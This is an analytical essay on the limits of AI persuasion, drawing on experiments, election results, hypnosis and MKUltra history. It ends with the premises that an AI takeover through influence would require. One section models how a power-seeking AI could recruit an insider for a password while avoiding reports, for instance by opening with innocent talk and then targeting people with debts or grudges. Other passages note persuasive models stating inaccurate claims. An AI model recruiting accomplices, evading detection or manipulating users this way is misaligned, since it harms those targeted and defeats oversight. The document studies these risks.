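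A cheap method can be worth using even if most people ignore it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared AI with ordinary campaigning, counting both whether people receive a message and whether they accept it. Simon reports that it estimated a cost of $48 to $75 per persuaded voter for AI, compared with $100 for traditional methods. A saving of roughly a quarter to a half would interest a campaign, but it is far from enough for mass control. The estimate relies partly on a simulation of what would happen in the real world.

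Simon considers getting people's attention the hard part of persuasion and expects it to limit AI for the foreseeable future. This is convincing for AI systems that write to strangers, but much less so for assistants like ChatGPT, whose users start the conversations themselves. An assistant would already have the user's attention, though it would still have to turn a request for help with a spreadsheet into an opportunity to influence them.

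### Reading the midterm results

Tadepalli also looks for AI's influence in the results of the 2026 midterms. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of it. If the adverts had changed many minds late in the campaign, he argues, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but they did worse.

Pew Research Center's *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (2026) found that the polls understated the Democrats' margin by at least two points in 23 of 27 races for governor and the Senate, and by about four points on average. Pew thought it was far too early to say why.

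A likely explanation is that the polls misjudged who would vote, more than how many people would change sides. Strength In Numbers, a newsletter that runs its own polls, attributes most of the error to turnout in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (2026). People who had voted for Harris in 2024 turned out at about 1.14 times the rate of Trump voters, but the newsletter's final poll had assumed 1.06. Its figures for people changing sides were about right. In the poll, 9% of Trump voters who said they would definitely vote backed Democrats for the House, compared with 7% of Trump voters in a survey of people who actually voted.

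If that analysis is correct, the four-point error provides little evidence about persuasion in either direction. The small gap in side-switching is in the direction that successful Republican adverts would produce, but it is within the margin of error. AI could have affected turnout too, but nobody has measured that.

Tadepalli's test would also miss any early effect, because the final polls would already include it. Strength In Numbers puts the typical polling error since 1998 at about 2.8 points, so a one-point AI effect could easily be mistaken for ordinary error. Most of the money went on AI-made adverts, which, unlike chatbots, can't answer a voter's objections. The results make a huge late swing from AI adverts unlikely, but they can't rule out a modest effect or show what millions of chatbot conversations would do.

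In May 2024, OpenAI published its first report on covert influence operations, describing five that had used its models. It rated none of them above 2 on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for posts that stay within one community on one platform, to 6, for operations that trigger a policy response or violence. Tadepalli notes that many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

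The count includes only operations that OpenAI caught. It would miss one that persuaded people without anyone noticing, because the posts would look like ordinary opinion. But OpenAI can find an operation through the operators' use of ChatGPT before they have an audience, so the sample isn't limited to campaigns that grew large enough to attract attention.

A large audience doesn't guarantee influence. Eady and colleagues (2023) studied exposure to Russia's covert Twitter campaign during the 2016 American election. They found that 1% of users, mostly strong Republicans, accounted for 70% of the exposure, and that exposure had no measurable link to changes in attitudes or voting. That campaign used human writers, so AI might do better, but it would have the same difficulty reaching people who didn't already agree.

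Linch gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the experiments. That lack is good evidence that AI messages from strangers had not moved large numbers of people by late 2026. It is weaker evidence about what AI could do, because few campaigns had used conversational AI and experiments may not bring out its full ability.

### One helper among many

An AI system that needs an accomplice doesn't have to change public opinion. Suppose it asks 300 technicians at different companies for a password, and each has a 1% chance of complying. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one complies is

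1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 95%

Now suppose that each of the 300 people also has a 5% chance of reporting the request. On average, about 15 would report it, and the chance that nobody does is 0.95<sup>300</sup>, or about 2 in 10 million. So although the system will probably find a helper, someone will almost certainly report it.

The order of events can matter more than the totals. If the system approaches people one at a time, and the first report would end its campaign, it needs to find a helper before it meets someone who reports it. The chance of that is

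*c* / (*c* + *r*)

where *c* is the chance that a person complies and *r* is the chance that they report. People who merely ignore the request drop out of the calculation. With the rates above, the chance is 1 / (1 + 5), or about 17%, so the original 95% gives a very misleading idea of the system's prospects if reports lead to quick action.

All of these rates are invented, but they show what better targeting would change:

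| Comply | Report | Approaches for a 95% chance of a helper | Chance that none of them reports | Chance of a helper before the first report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 299 | 2 in 10 million | 17% |
| 10% | 5% | 29 | 23% | 67% |
| 10% | 1% | 29 | 75% | 91% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 299 | 74% | 91% |

The last two rows show that a system can succeed with a low compliance rate if very few people report it. It could reduce reports by starting with an innocent conversation, such as one about server maintenance, which would give people no reason to call the police. It might then make the criminal request only to people who had mentioned debts or a grudge against their employer. It is unknown whether AI can choose targets ten times better than chance.

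Reports also won't stop a campaign unless someone connects them and acts. Companies receive fraudulent emails every day, and a technician who reports one may get only an automatic thank-you. If the 300 requests came from different accounts, each of the 15 reports might look like an isolated case.

The assumption of independence could also fail if one warning reached everyone. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the industry has just issued a warning. If it has, nobody complies, and if it hasn't, 2% do. The average rate is still 1%, but the chance of finding a helper among 300 people falls from 95% to about 50%. Asking more people can't raise that chance above 50%, because a warning would stop all of them.

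None of this gives the system much power over a technician chosen in advance, who still has a 1% chance of complying. Asking her 300 times wouldn't raise that to 95%, because whatever made her refuse the first request would probably make her refuse the others too.

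## Whether anyone could be made to do anything

An AI system with arbitrary control over people would have no need to try 300 technicians. It could choose the one it wanted and make her give up the password at the first attempt. Nobody has demonstrated such a power, but there is an argument that a sufficiently intelligent system would have it:

1. For every act a person is physically able to perform, there is some state of their brain that would produce it.
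2. Some sequence of words, sounds or images would put their brain into that state.
3. A sufficiently intelligent system could find the sequence.
4. The system could deliver the sequence before anything interrupted it.

The claim that AI could make anyone do anything is false if even one person would never do one particular thing. That would be little comfort if the system could control everyone else.

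### Acts, brain states and words

Few people who study the brain doubt that brain states produce acts, but words may not be able to produce the brain state that a given act requires. For example, an anaesthetic can make a person unconscious in under a minute, but nobody knows of a sentence that does the same.

Control engineers describe this gap with a *reachable set*. The reachable set *R*(*x*<sub>0</sub>) contains every state that some sequence of inputs could lead to from a system's current state, *x*<sub>0</sub>. Let *A* be the set of brain states that would produce the act. The claim about brain states means only that *A* isn't empty. Arbitrary control also requires *A* to overlap with *R*(*x*<sub>0</sub>) for every person and every act.

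The set of brain states a person can be brought into also depends on the time available. Most adults could reach a state that produces fluent Finnish through a few years of lessons, but not by reading ten words.

There is a serious argument that experience can change people in a great many ways, and perhaps the right experiences could make anyone do anything. The argument is much weaker when applied to a conversation with an adult. A gang member may do things that would horrify a peaceful neighbour, and much of the difference between them comes from what they have seen and heard. But those experiences shaped growing brains over decades, alongside genes, hunger and injuries. The Chinese programme of thought reform controlled adults' surroundings for years and still converted few of those Lifton interviewed.

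The right input can clearly get people to do many things. Shouting "fire" can empty a building, and callers posing as police officers have talked some people into serious crimes. The dispute is about acts that a particular person would refuse whatever they believed about the situation.

### Pictures built to mislead

The main reason to suspect that people have hidden weaknesses comes from image-recognition software. An *adversarial example* is an input altered to make a system give a wrong answer. A program calculates how a slight change to each pixel would affect a neural network's answer, makes the changes that best push it towards a wrong one, and repeats the process. The network may then label a bear as a truck, while a person still sees a bear with some faint noise.

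Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether such pictures could mislead people too. They added a layer to ten networks to blur pictures roughly as the eye does, then built images to fool all ten at once. The 38 participants saw each image for about 63 milliseconds and had to say, for example, whether it showed a cat or a dog.

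People made more mistakes when the researchers had altered a picture of a cat towards "dog" than when they had added the same alteration upside down. People also chose "dog" over "cat" more often than chance would predict when the picture was of an aeroplane altered towards "dog", so the alterations did more than make the pictures harder to recognise. With unlimited time, people generally weren't fooled.

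*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) removed the time limit and made the alterations much smaller. Participants saw two nearly identical copies of a picture, such as one of an omelette, and chose the one that looked more like a cat. With the smallest alterations, their choices matched the researchers' aim 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A neural network not used to build the images matched it 85.3% of the time. Participants' answers for the same pair of pictures changed with the question, so they weren't simply choosing the clearer copy.

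Results from such tasks need careful interpretation, because people have to choose something even when neither picture looks like a cat. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, examined earlier evidence that people classify these images as the networks do. They found that participants were often guessing from superficial features such as colour, and that agreement fell to near chance after controlling for the design of the experiments.

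A different kind of network had a far larger effect. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) used networks trained to resist small alterations. Misleading these networks took changes that also affected people. Participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and picked one of nine animals. When the researchers altered pictures to steer answers away from the true animal, about 90% of answers were wrong. When they steered answers toward a particular wrong animal, people chose it 60% of the time. Alterations of the same size made with an ordinary network had almost no effect.

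| Experiment | Change to each colour value, as a share of its full range | Viewing time | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | Up to 13% | 0.06 seconds | 4 to 9 percentage points more mistakes |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, smallest change | Under 1% | Unlimited | 52% chose as intended (chance: 50%) |
| Gaziv and colleagues | Typically about 8% | 0.2 seconds | 60% chose the intended animal (chance: 11%) |

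The first effect size comes from the 2023 paper by Veerabadran and colleagues, which appears to report the same experiment, since the participant numbers match exactly. The third row shows real control over what people report seeing. But a picture of a dog altered that much may look somewhat like a cat, in which case calling it a cat is hardly a mistake.

None of these experiments steered people into doing anything beyond pressing a button, and the participants had no reason to prefer one answer. Altered pictures could help with deception, for instance by making a guard misread a screen at a glance. But someone who misreads a picture still decides how to act on what they think they see.

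### Sentences and simple games

Words matter more than pictures for an AI system that can only talk. In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024) looked for sentences that would make the brain's language areas unusually active or quiet. Five people read 1,000 six-word sentences in a scanner that measures changes in blood oxygen, a sign of brain activity. The researchers used the results to build a model that predicted the brain's response to any sentence from how GPT2-XL, an older language model, processed it internally. They then searched about 1.8 million sentences for those with the highest and lowest predicted responses.

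In three new people, the chosen sentences produced a response 85.7% higher or 97.5% lower than ordinary sentences did. When the researchers grouped similar sentences together for another four people, the effects were smaller, at 12.9% and 56.6%.

The researchers behind these percentages controlled only the overall level of activity in the language areas. Surprising or badly formed sentences, such as "Turin loves me not, nor will", tended to raise it, while "We were sitting on the couch" lowered it. An odd sentence probably makes the reader work harder to understand it, which is very different from giving them a chosen thought, let alone making them act on it.

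In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) used a neural network to steer people's choices. In their first game, people repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a smiling face when their choice earned a reward. The researchers trained one network to imitate 484 people who had played a normal version, and a second to steer the first towards one square. The second network had to assign 25 rewards to each square, but it could choose when. It tended to put rewards on the other square when the player was unlikely to pick it, so the player rarely saw them. When it was used on 157 new players, they chose the target square 70% of the time, though equal rewards might suggest 50%.

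In the second game, players had to press a key for a common shape but not for a rare one. Changing the order of the shapes raised the average number of mistakes in 350 rounds from 9.5 to 11.7. In the third game, players could invest money with the software, which decided how much to pay back. A version trained to maximise its own earnings repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments, and returned nothing in the last round.

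Of the experiments in this research, the first game came closest to making people do something, but it was still far from arbitrary control. Players had no reason to care which square they picked except for the rewards, which the software controlled. Even so, in three choices out of ten they didn't pick the square it was steering them toward.

### Hypnosis and the CIA

Long before AI, people hoped or feared that hypnosis could override someone's will. The early researchers Rowland and Young reported that hypnotised people would grasp a dangerous snake, reach into concentrated acid and throw the acid at an assistant. Orne (1962), in *Antisocial behavior and hypnosis*, reviewed such claims and concluded that nobody had settled whether hypnosis could make people harm themselves or others.

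In *Social control in the psychological experiment* (1965), the psychiatrist Martin Orne and his colleague Frederick Evans repeated Young's experiment but added people who were only pretending to be hypnotised. Five of the six hypnotised people carried out the acts, and so did all six pretenders. People who were neither hypnotised nor pretending often complied too. They assumed, correctly, that the experimenters would not let anyone get hurt.

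The experiment shows that the dramatic acts were no evidence of a special power of hypnosis, because trust in the experimenter was enough to explain them. The groups were too small to show that hypnosis adds nothing. Trust may also have been enough to explain what some of Milgram's volunteers did.

According to John Marks's 1979 history *The Search for the "Manchurian Candidate"*, a CIA officer called Morse Allen hypnotised a secretary in 1954 and told her to shoot a sleeping colleague. She picked up a pistol, not knowing it was unloaded, and pulled the trigger. Allen doubted that this proved much, since she might have trusted him not to let her kill anyone.

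The agency's best-known effort was MKUltra, which began in 1953 under the chemist Sidney Gottlieb. It paid for research on LSD, hypnosis, electric shocks and isolation at dozens of universities, hospitals and prisons, often on people who had not consented. Frank Olson, an army scientist, fell to his death from a hotel window days after Gottlieb's team secretly gave him LSD. In Montreal, the psychiatrist Ewen Cameron kept patients asleep with drugs for weeks, gave them repeated electric shocks and played them recorded messages thousands of times. He hoped to erase old patterns of behaviour and install new ones. Many patients lost memories, but there is no good evidence that he could install new behaviour.

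As the work ended in the early 1970s, Gottlieb judged that the drugs and techniques affected people too unpredictably to be useful in operations. The CIA destroyed most of MKUltra's files in 1973, so the record is incomplete. But a reliable method of control would have been extremely valuable, and the agency seems to have kept recruiting agents with money, ideology and blackmail, which suggests it never found one. This failure is evidence against crude methods, especially drugs and repetition, but weaker evidence against messages designed with a detailed model of one person, an approach nobody could attempt in the 1950s.

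### What stands in the way

A program that builds an adversarial image can usually inspect every connection in the network it attacks. No one can do that with a living brain, which has about 86 billion neurons, and a conversation reveals little about them. But an attacker may not need that much detail. Gaziv and colleagues used no data from people to build their images, yet the images worked on people because human vision is much the same from one person to the next. But whether a technician would betray her employer depends on her own debts, marriage and loyalties, though she may have told an AI about all of these over a year of conversation.

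The channel is also narrow. Speech in many languages carries roughly 39 bits of information a second, or about 140,000 bits an hour, while the brain has around 100 trillion connections. A speaker therefore can't specify a listener's brain state piece by piece, but a short message can be enough to prompt an action. People who hear "Fire" can work out how to leave the building. The narrow channel matters most when the listener has no existing motive for the act, because the message then has to supply much more.

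Brains may also be chaotic, meaning that tiny differences grow quickly. If an error in predicting brain activity doubled every tenth of a second, it would be about a thousand times larger after one second. Planning a person's exact thoughts an hour ahead would then be hopeless, however intelligent the planner. But a driver can steer a car without predicting every gust of wind, by watching the road and correcting. In the game with two squares, the software likewise adjusted to each player's choices. Behaviour, such as when the technician takes her lunch break, can also be predictable even when individual neurons aren't.

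People differ as well, so an input that works on one may fail on another. Dezfouli and colleagues built another version of their software to steer a simple learning algorithm. When they tried it on the network that imitated people, the network made the intended choice only 58.1% of the time, compared with 76.4% for the version built for people. A system could reduce this problem by modelling each target separately, if it had enough information about each one.

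Perhaps the hardest obstacle is that the system can't practice on its target. Gaziv and colleagues adjusted each image through hundreds or thousands of steps, and the network stayed the same throughout. A technician would remember a failed attempt and might report it. Dezfouli and colleagues considered it impractical to train their software directly on people, so they trained it on an imitation, but the effect shrank only from 76.4% to 70% with real players.

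They got that result using records of hundreds of people playing the same game. Nobody has comparable records of people doing things they would normally never do, so a model would have to guess far beyond its data. Tuckute and colleagues had this problem with a second approach, in which they altered sentences step by step instead of searching for existing ones. They raised brain activity by 57% but couldn't lower it, probably because many of the new sentences resembled word lists, which their model had never seen.

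Finally, the system has to find the right message. A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows about 10<sup>43</sup> ten-word sequences, far too many to test one by one. Without a good model to guide the search, extra intelligence wouldn't help much.

The same number also supports the other side of the argument. If all eight billion people alive heard 10,000 words a day for a century, they would hear only about 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> ten-word messages. So Caplan can't base his confidence that no ten words could make him kill himself on people having tried most of the possible messages. Most of the untried messages are gibberish, but that doesn't rule them out, since the alterations that fool image-recognition networks also look meaningless to people.

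Failure to find a method is weak evidence against its existence if nobody has searched well. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a method of arbitrary control exists, and that past efforts would have had a 10% chance of finding it. The failure of those efforts should lower the estimate only to about 18%. In the work on images, for example, human vision seemed stable against changes of a certain size until researchers used better networks to find changes of that size that altered what people saw.

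This reply shows that the question is open, but it gives no evidence that such messages exist. The same reasoning could defend a belief in magic spells. The system would also have to overcome all of the obstacles for every person and every act. Arbitrary control through conversation therefore looks very unlikely, although nobody has proved it impossible.

### Recording and stimulating the brain

Better prediction would be one reason to reconsider. *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* is both the title and the main finding of a study of brain responses to language. This suggests that models like the one Tuckute and colleagues used could improve, but scanner noise and differences between people limit how much. With three participants, Tuckute and colleagues estimated that even a perfect model's predictions would have a correlation of only 0.62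 with the measured responses, compared with 0.43 for their model.

Detailed recordings of one person's brain during a conversation would be more worrying. They would give an AI system information about that particular brain, including how each sentence affected it, so the system could change its approach before the person said or did anything. Today's scanners can't make such recordings secretly, since the person has to lie still inside a large machine.

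Stimulating the brain directly avoids the need to find the right words. Doctors can make someone's thumb twitch with a magnetic pulse to the part of the brain that controls movement. In the mid-twentieth century, the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield moved patients' hands by stimulating their exposed brains during surgery, and the patients told him that he, not they, had caused the movement. So moving an arm one inch to the left, the example at the top of the scale of influence, is possible with the right equipment. Getting a person to walk to a server room and type a password would require coordinating a long series of movements or making the person want to do it.

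Making someone want to do something may be easier. In 2002, Sanjiv Talwar and colleagues steered rats through mazes by remote control, using brain electrodes that signalled left or right and rewarded the rats for turning correctly. The rats were learning to earn a reward, so this was closer to inducement than to direct control of their movements, but the electrodes delivered the reward straight to the brain. If an AI system controlled a similar implant in a person, the limits on what words can make people do would protect that person much less.

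Researchers could convincingly test for arbitrary control through words without using implants or asking anyone to do something dangerous. They could choose people in advance, ask each to do something harmless that they had firmly refused to do, and randomly assign them either a message designed for them or an ordinary appeal. If the designed messages worked on nearly everyone at the first attempt, across many different acts and without lies or payment, the case for arbitrary control would be much stronger.

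## Whether persuasion has a ceiling

An AI system that can't force anyone to do anything might still become more persuasive as it becomes more capable. How far this could go depends on how much extra skill helps in persuasion. In noughts and crosses, a ten-year-old who knows the right moves can always force a draw, so even a superintelligence couldn't beat her. Chess programs, by contrast, kept improving after they were already far stronger than the best human players.

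A *ceiling of persuasion* is the level of influence that no increase in the persuader's ability could exceed under given conditions. The conditions differ between four settings:

| Setting | What might limit any persuader | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One message | The writer can't answer objections | Large experiments |
| One conversation | Time, attention and existing beliefs | Large experiments |
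| A relationship lasting years | Boredom, distrust and other relationships | Mostly indirect |
| A population that rivals also try to persuade | The rivals' replies, and who gets heard | Mostly indirect |

A ceiling in one setting doesn't imply the same ceiling in another. A persuader who has got all they can from a single message may do better by answering objections. A persuader who could move anyone 30 points in private might not move an electorate at all if an equally good rival argued the other side.

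### What size and training add

*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on single messages. In its spring 2024 experiment, 25,982 American adults gave their opinion on a policy. Some first read a message of about 200 words, written by human researchers or one of 24 AI models. The models ranged from 70 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to probably at least 300 billion.

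A model of average size moved readers 5.8 points, and each tenfold increase in size added about 2.9 points. Going from 7 to 70 billion parameters would therefore help as much as going from 70 to 700 billion, though the second step takes ten times as many extra parameters. The two most advanced models, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, were not clearly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters.

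Larger models may have done better mainly because they wrote coherently, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Once the researchers adjusted for these basics, model size no longer clearly predicted persuasiveness. The most advanced models already had perfect scores on the basics, so they could not become more persuasive by improving on them.

In the 2025 British experiments on conversations by Hackenburg and colleagues, training a model with ten times as much computing power made it 1.6 points more persuasive. The gain was 1.8 points among models that the researchers had adapted for conversation in the same way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a figure of about 1.8. Among models that AI companies had finished training by their own methods, the gain was only 0.3 points and could plausibly have been zero.

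The later stages of training seem to matter more than size. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024, though the researchers believed the two were the same size. Based on the trend for computing power, a hundredfold increase would add only 3.2 points.

The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. Training them to imitate about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations made no clear difference. A second method generated at least 12 possible replies, used another AI model to predict how far each would move the listener, and sent the best one. This added 2.3 points for freely available models, and one of them, small enough to run on a laptop, became about as persuasive as the August 2024 GPT-4o. The method added only 0.6 points for the companies' own models, perhaps because their possible replies were too similar.

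Models were often less accurate when they were more persuasive. When the March 2025 GPT-4o was told to supply information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combinations of model, training, instruction and personalisation would shift people's views by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination. Nearly 30% of the claims made by the most persuasive combinations were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

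It is less clear how much more persuasive an AI becomes when it tailors messages to its listener. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) contrasts the small effect of tailoring in the British experiments with a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues, which found that messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages clearly outperformed a generic one. The British experiments found that conversation had a clear advantage of about three points, so the benefit of interaction may depend on the model and the study design.

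### Newer models

Results from 2026 don't settle whether AI is still becoming more persuasive. In the contest with debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues found an average effect of 13.9 points for AI, compared with 10.6 for models given the same kind of instruction in the 2025 experiments. The newer models may have been more persuasive, but the debaters had chosen proposals they expected to argue well, which could have helped the AI too.

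Chen and colleagues tested two generations of models in 2025, but in the second experiment they changed the design so that every AI argued against the participant's existing view. They tested Grok 4 in both experiments, which provides a rough check on how much the change mattered. Grok 4's effect fell from 18.8 to 12.0 points on immigration and from 12.7 to 10.7 on the minimum wage, presumably because of the new design.

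The average lead of the other companies' models over Grok grew from about 2 to 5 points on immigration and from about 1 to 4 on the minimum wage. This suggests that the newer models were more persuasive, but the estimates are imprecise.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) averages older studies, adding them in order of date, and finds that AI went from slightly less persuasive than people to about equal. It cautions that better models may not be the reason, because later studies used more conversation and personalisation. The 2026 contest ended in May, so it can't show what models released since then could do.

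### Ten times as many claims

In the 2026 contest, going from the slowed AI's 12 claims per conversation to the unrestricted AI's 37 came with 4.2 extra points. That increase in claims is log<sub>2</sub>(37/12), or about 1.6 doublings, so the gain was about 2.6 points per doubling. As an illustration, if that rate held, making ten times as many claims (another 3.3 doublings) would add about 9 points.

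That answer depends almost entirely on the assumption that every doubling adds the same amount. Other curves pass through the same two results:

| Assumed pattern | Extra points from 370 claims instead of 37 |
|---|---|
| Every claim adds the same amount | 56 |
| Every doubling adds the same amount | 9 |
| The effect levels off exponentially | 0.4 |

The first row is impossible for many people, since someone who starts at 60 on a 100-point scale can rise by only 40. Two results are too few to tell which of the other rows is right. The calculation also assumes that the extra claims caused the extra persuasion, which the contest didn't prove. At the AI's usual rate, 370 claims would take about 19,000 words, or roughly 80 minutes of reading, so few people would finish.

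More data doesn't remove the problem. In the single-message study, Hackenburg and colleagues compared several curves. The best-fitting one levelled off and predicted that a model a hundred times larger than 300 billion parameters would gain about 1.25 points. Another curve that fitted only somewhat worse implied a gain of perhaps 5 points.

A fitted curve also can't predict how well a new method of influence will work, because it describes only the methods that produced the data. The researchers estimated a ceiling of about 12 points for single messages from models without special training in persuasion. No one could have worked out from that figure how much a model would gain by answering objections. Results from short conversations likewise can't predict the effect of an AI that has known someone for years, or one that also controls what they read.

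### Einstein and the cat

Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, argued in a 2016 talk that great intelligence doesn't guarantee influence. In his example, Einstein can't persuade an unwilling cat to get into a carrier, so he has to use force, and even that might fail.

Owners get cats to the vet by leaving food in the carrier for a week or closing the other doors. These methods depend on knowing about cats and controlling their surroundings, so their success supports Cegłowski's doubts about talk more than doubts about influence in general. Cats also can't understand arguments, whereas people can respond to a new fact, a promise or a story. The example shows that an intelligent persuader may fail, but not where the ceiling is for people.

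### Skill and practice

Another argument for a low ceiling is that social outcomes are noisy. Fields where a few experts beat everyone else, such as chess, usually have clear rules and reliable results. A politician's success may depend as much on the economy as on skill with words, which also makes it hard to learn what worked.

The 2026 contest gives this argument some support. The elite debaters averaged almost nine years of competitive experience, yet they moved people only 3.6 points further than untrained crowd workers did. In chess, players with that much experience would beat beginners in nearly every game. When the AI had to write at a human pace, it only tied with the coached debaters, as one would expect if a short conversation at that pace could move people by at most about 10 points.

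The tie could also be a coincidence, since nobody had trained the AI to be as persuasive as possible in 50-word messages. Either way, the unrestricted AI exceeded 10 points by writing more and faster, so people could be moved further than any of the human persuaders moved them.

A related argument is that evolution may have brought people much closer to the limit of what is possible in persuasion than in mathematics, where AI has improved rapidly. Our ancestors' survival depended on persuading others and resisting bad advice, but not on proving theorems.

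But evolution shaped people who tire, forget and talk to only a few others at a time. *Artificial Influence* (2023) points out that an AI never tires, can write many replies and choose the best, and can learn from its conversations with everyone else. Few people who practise persuasion can also measure their results. A canvasser knows who donated but rarely whose opinion changed. When the debaters learned whose opinions had changed, they improved by only about one point, but they had just two coaching sessions.

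Choosing among more replies has diminishing returns. Suppose the persuasiveness of a model's possible replies follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, and the model can always identify the best one. Choosing from 12 replies would then beat a random reply by about 1.6 points on average, choosing from 1,000 by 3.2, and from a million by 4.9. The gains would be smaller if the model sometimes chose wrongly. To gain much more, it would need better or more varied replies.

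### Learning from real people

An AI seems to need people to learn what persuades them, whereas it can check millions of mathematical proofs without them. This makes feedback on persuasion slower and more expensive, though an AI company may still be able to afford it. For the 2025 experiments, researchers used 56,283 conversations to train the model that picked replies. If each conversation took nine minutes and participants earned £12 an hour, they would have cost about £100,000.

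Companies also have records of vast numbers of ordinary conversations, in which some users say they have changed their minds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that training on users' approval can reward manipulation even when nobody intends it. But a user who types "good point" may only be ending an argument politely. Companies would also have to wait a year to learn what changes someone's mind for that long, unless some earlier sign predicts it.

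An AI could practice persuasion faster on other AI systems that imitate people, but it might learn the imitations' weaknesses instead of people's. This method would work best for common situations, where there are plenty of records to imitate, and worst for rare, high-stakes decisions.

Listeners can also learn to be more wary, as people seemed to do in Schoenegger and colleagues' quiz experiment after Claude had misled them. But knowing that AI wrote a message may not protect them. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not reduce their effect. An AI that is usually honest also gives people little reason to become wary before it misleads them on the one occasion that matters.

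### A year of conversations

Over a year, an AI could remember which appeals had worked on a particular person and try again when one failed. Results for single conversations say little about how large the total effect could be. Suppose that each conversation adds 10 points and 40% of the effect remains a month later, as in the 2025 experiments. If that rate of fading stays constant and every conversation adds another 10 points, monthly conversations would build up to

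10 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 17 points

measured just after each one. Weekly conversations would build up to about 53 points, since 81% of the effect would remain after a week. But if each conversation only restored what had faded, the total would never exceed 10.

The larger figure is probably too high, because people would hear the best arguments early and those who were easy to persuade would soon have changed their minds about as much as they were going to. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, people also enjoyed the friendlier AI less as the weeks passed. But the calculation leaves out trust, which might grow as the AI proved useful and make later appeals more effective.

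### When both sides have an AI

A rival can limit a persuader's influence even if individual listeners are easy to move. In a simple model of a public campaign, each side's effect is the share of people it reaches multiplied by how far it moves them. If one campaign's AI reaches 40% of voters and moves them 10 points, while a rival's better AI reaches 20% and moves them 14 points, the first campaign wins by

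0.4 × 10 − 0.2 × 14 = 1.2 points

on average. The less persuasive AI wins because more people hear it. Real effects may not add up this neatly, since hearing both sides could make people distrust both.

Equal access to AI therefore doesn't guarantee a fair contest. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI companies could also make it unfair by deciding which positions their models will argue for. They didn't test AI systems against each other, so their results can't show how much of a 13.9-point effect would remain after a good reply.

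*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello et al., 2026) provides some evidence on whether replies can counter persuasion. GPT-4o discussed conspiracy theories with people who were unsure about them, and made some of them more inclined to believe the theories. A later conversation in which the AI corrected the false claims reversed the effect, but the researchers arranged that conversation and knew exactly what to correct.

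Outside an experiment, someone has to notice that a correction is needed. Rivals can answer a public advert, but not a private conversation they don't know about. An AI could also influence the people its target would ask for a second opinion, as in the example of the politician and his aide. A second AI that read all the target's messages might expose this, if it didn't share the first one's aims.

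### Whether truth has an advantage

If true claims were much easier to argue for than false ones, good replies would tend to correct lies without undermining honest arguments. The quiz by Schoenegger and colleagues gives some support for the idea that true claims are easier to argue for, though its raw results suggest the opposite. Claude lowered accuracy more when arguing for wrong answers than it raised accuracy when arguing for right ones.

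But people working alone got about 70% of the questions right, so there were far more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to correct. Claude corrected the equivalent of 41% of the wrong answers and spoiled about 22% of the right ones. Human persuaders corrected 26% and spoiled 11%. Both were therefore about twice as effective when arguing for the truth as when arguing against it. Part of this advantage may come from guessing, since people who choose a wrong answer at random have little reason to defend it.

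In conversations about policy, false claims seem to persuade about as well as accurate ones. In the 2026 contest, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and with people feeling they had learned a lot. In one of the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to use fabricated information, but this didn't make it more persuasive. That was a weak test of lying, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

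Costello and colleagues likewise found that GPT-4o could strengthen belief in conspiracy theories about as well as it could weaken it, but it became much worse at promoting them when told to use only accurate information. A liar can keep inventing evidence after an honest persuader might have run out of supporting facts. Truth may therefore have an advantage only if something stops the liar, such as an opponent who can expose the inventions.

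Khan and colleagues tested that kind of contest in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two AI systems argued for different answers to a question about a story that the human judges couldn't read. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. Making the debaters more persuasive also tended to make the judges more accurate. But the debaters could quote the story, and software confirmed which quotations were real. Voters who hear two AI systems disagree about what a tax will do in ten years have no such text to check.

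## What takeover arguments require of persuasion

An AI that persuaded millions of voters to oppose a tax would have changed a policy without gaining any power for itself. *AI takeover* means AI systems gaining power over human affairs that people can't take back. Arguments that this could happen through influence over people share five premises:

1. An AI system seeks power and can communicate with people.
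2. Enough of those people do what it needs.
3. They control something that matters, such as money, weapons or computers, or can gain control of it.
4. Nobody detects and stops the effort in time.
5. People can't take back the power that the system gains.

The conclusion needs all five to be true. If each has a 50% chance of being true given the ones before it, a takeover attempt has a 3% chance of success. If each has a 90% chance, the chance of success is 59%. Several attempts by different routes would have a better chance than one, unless the first failure alerted everyone.

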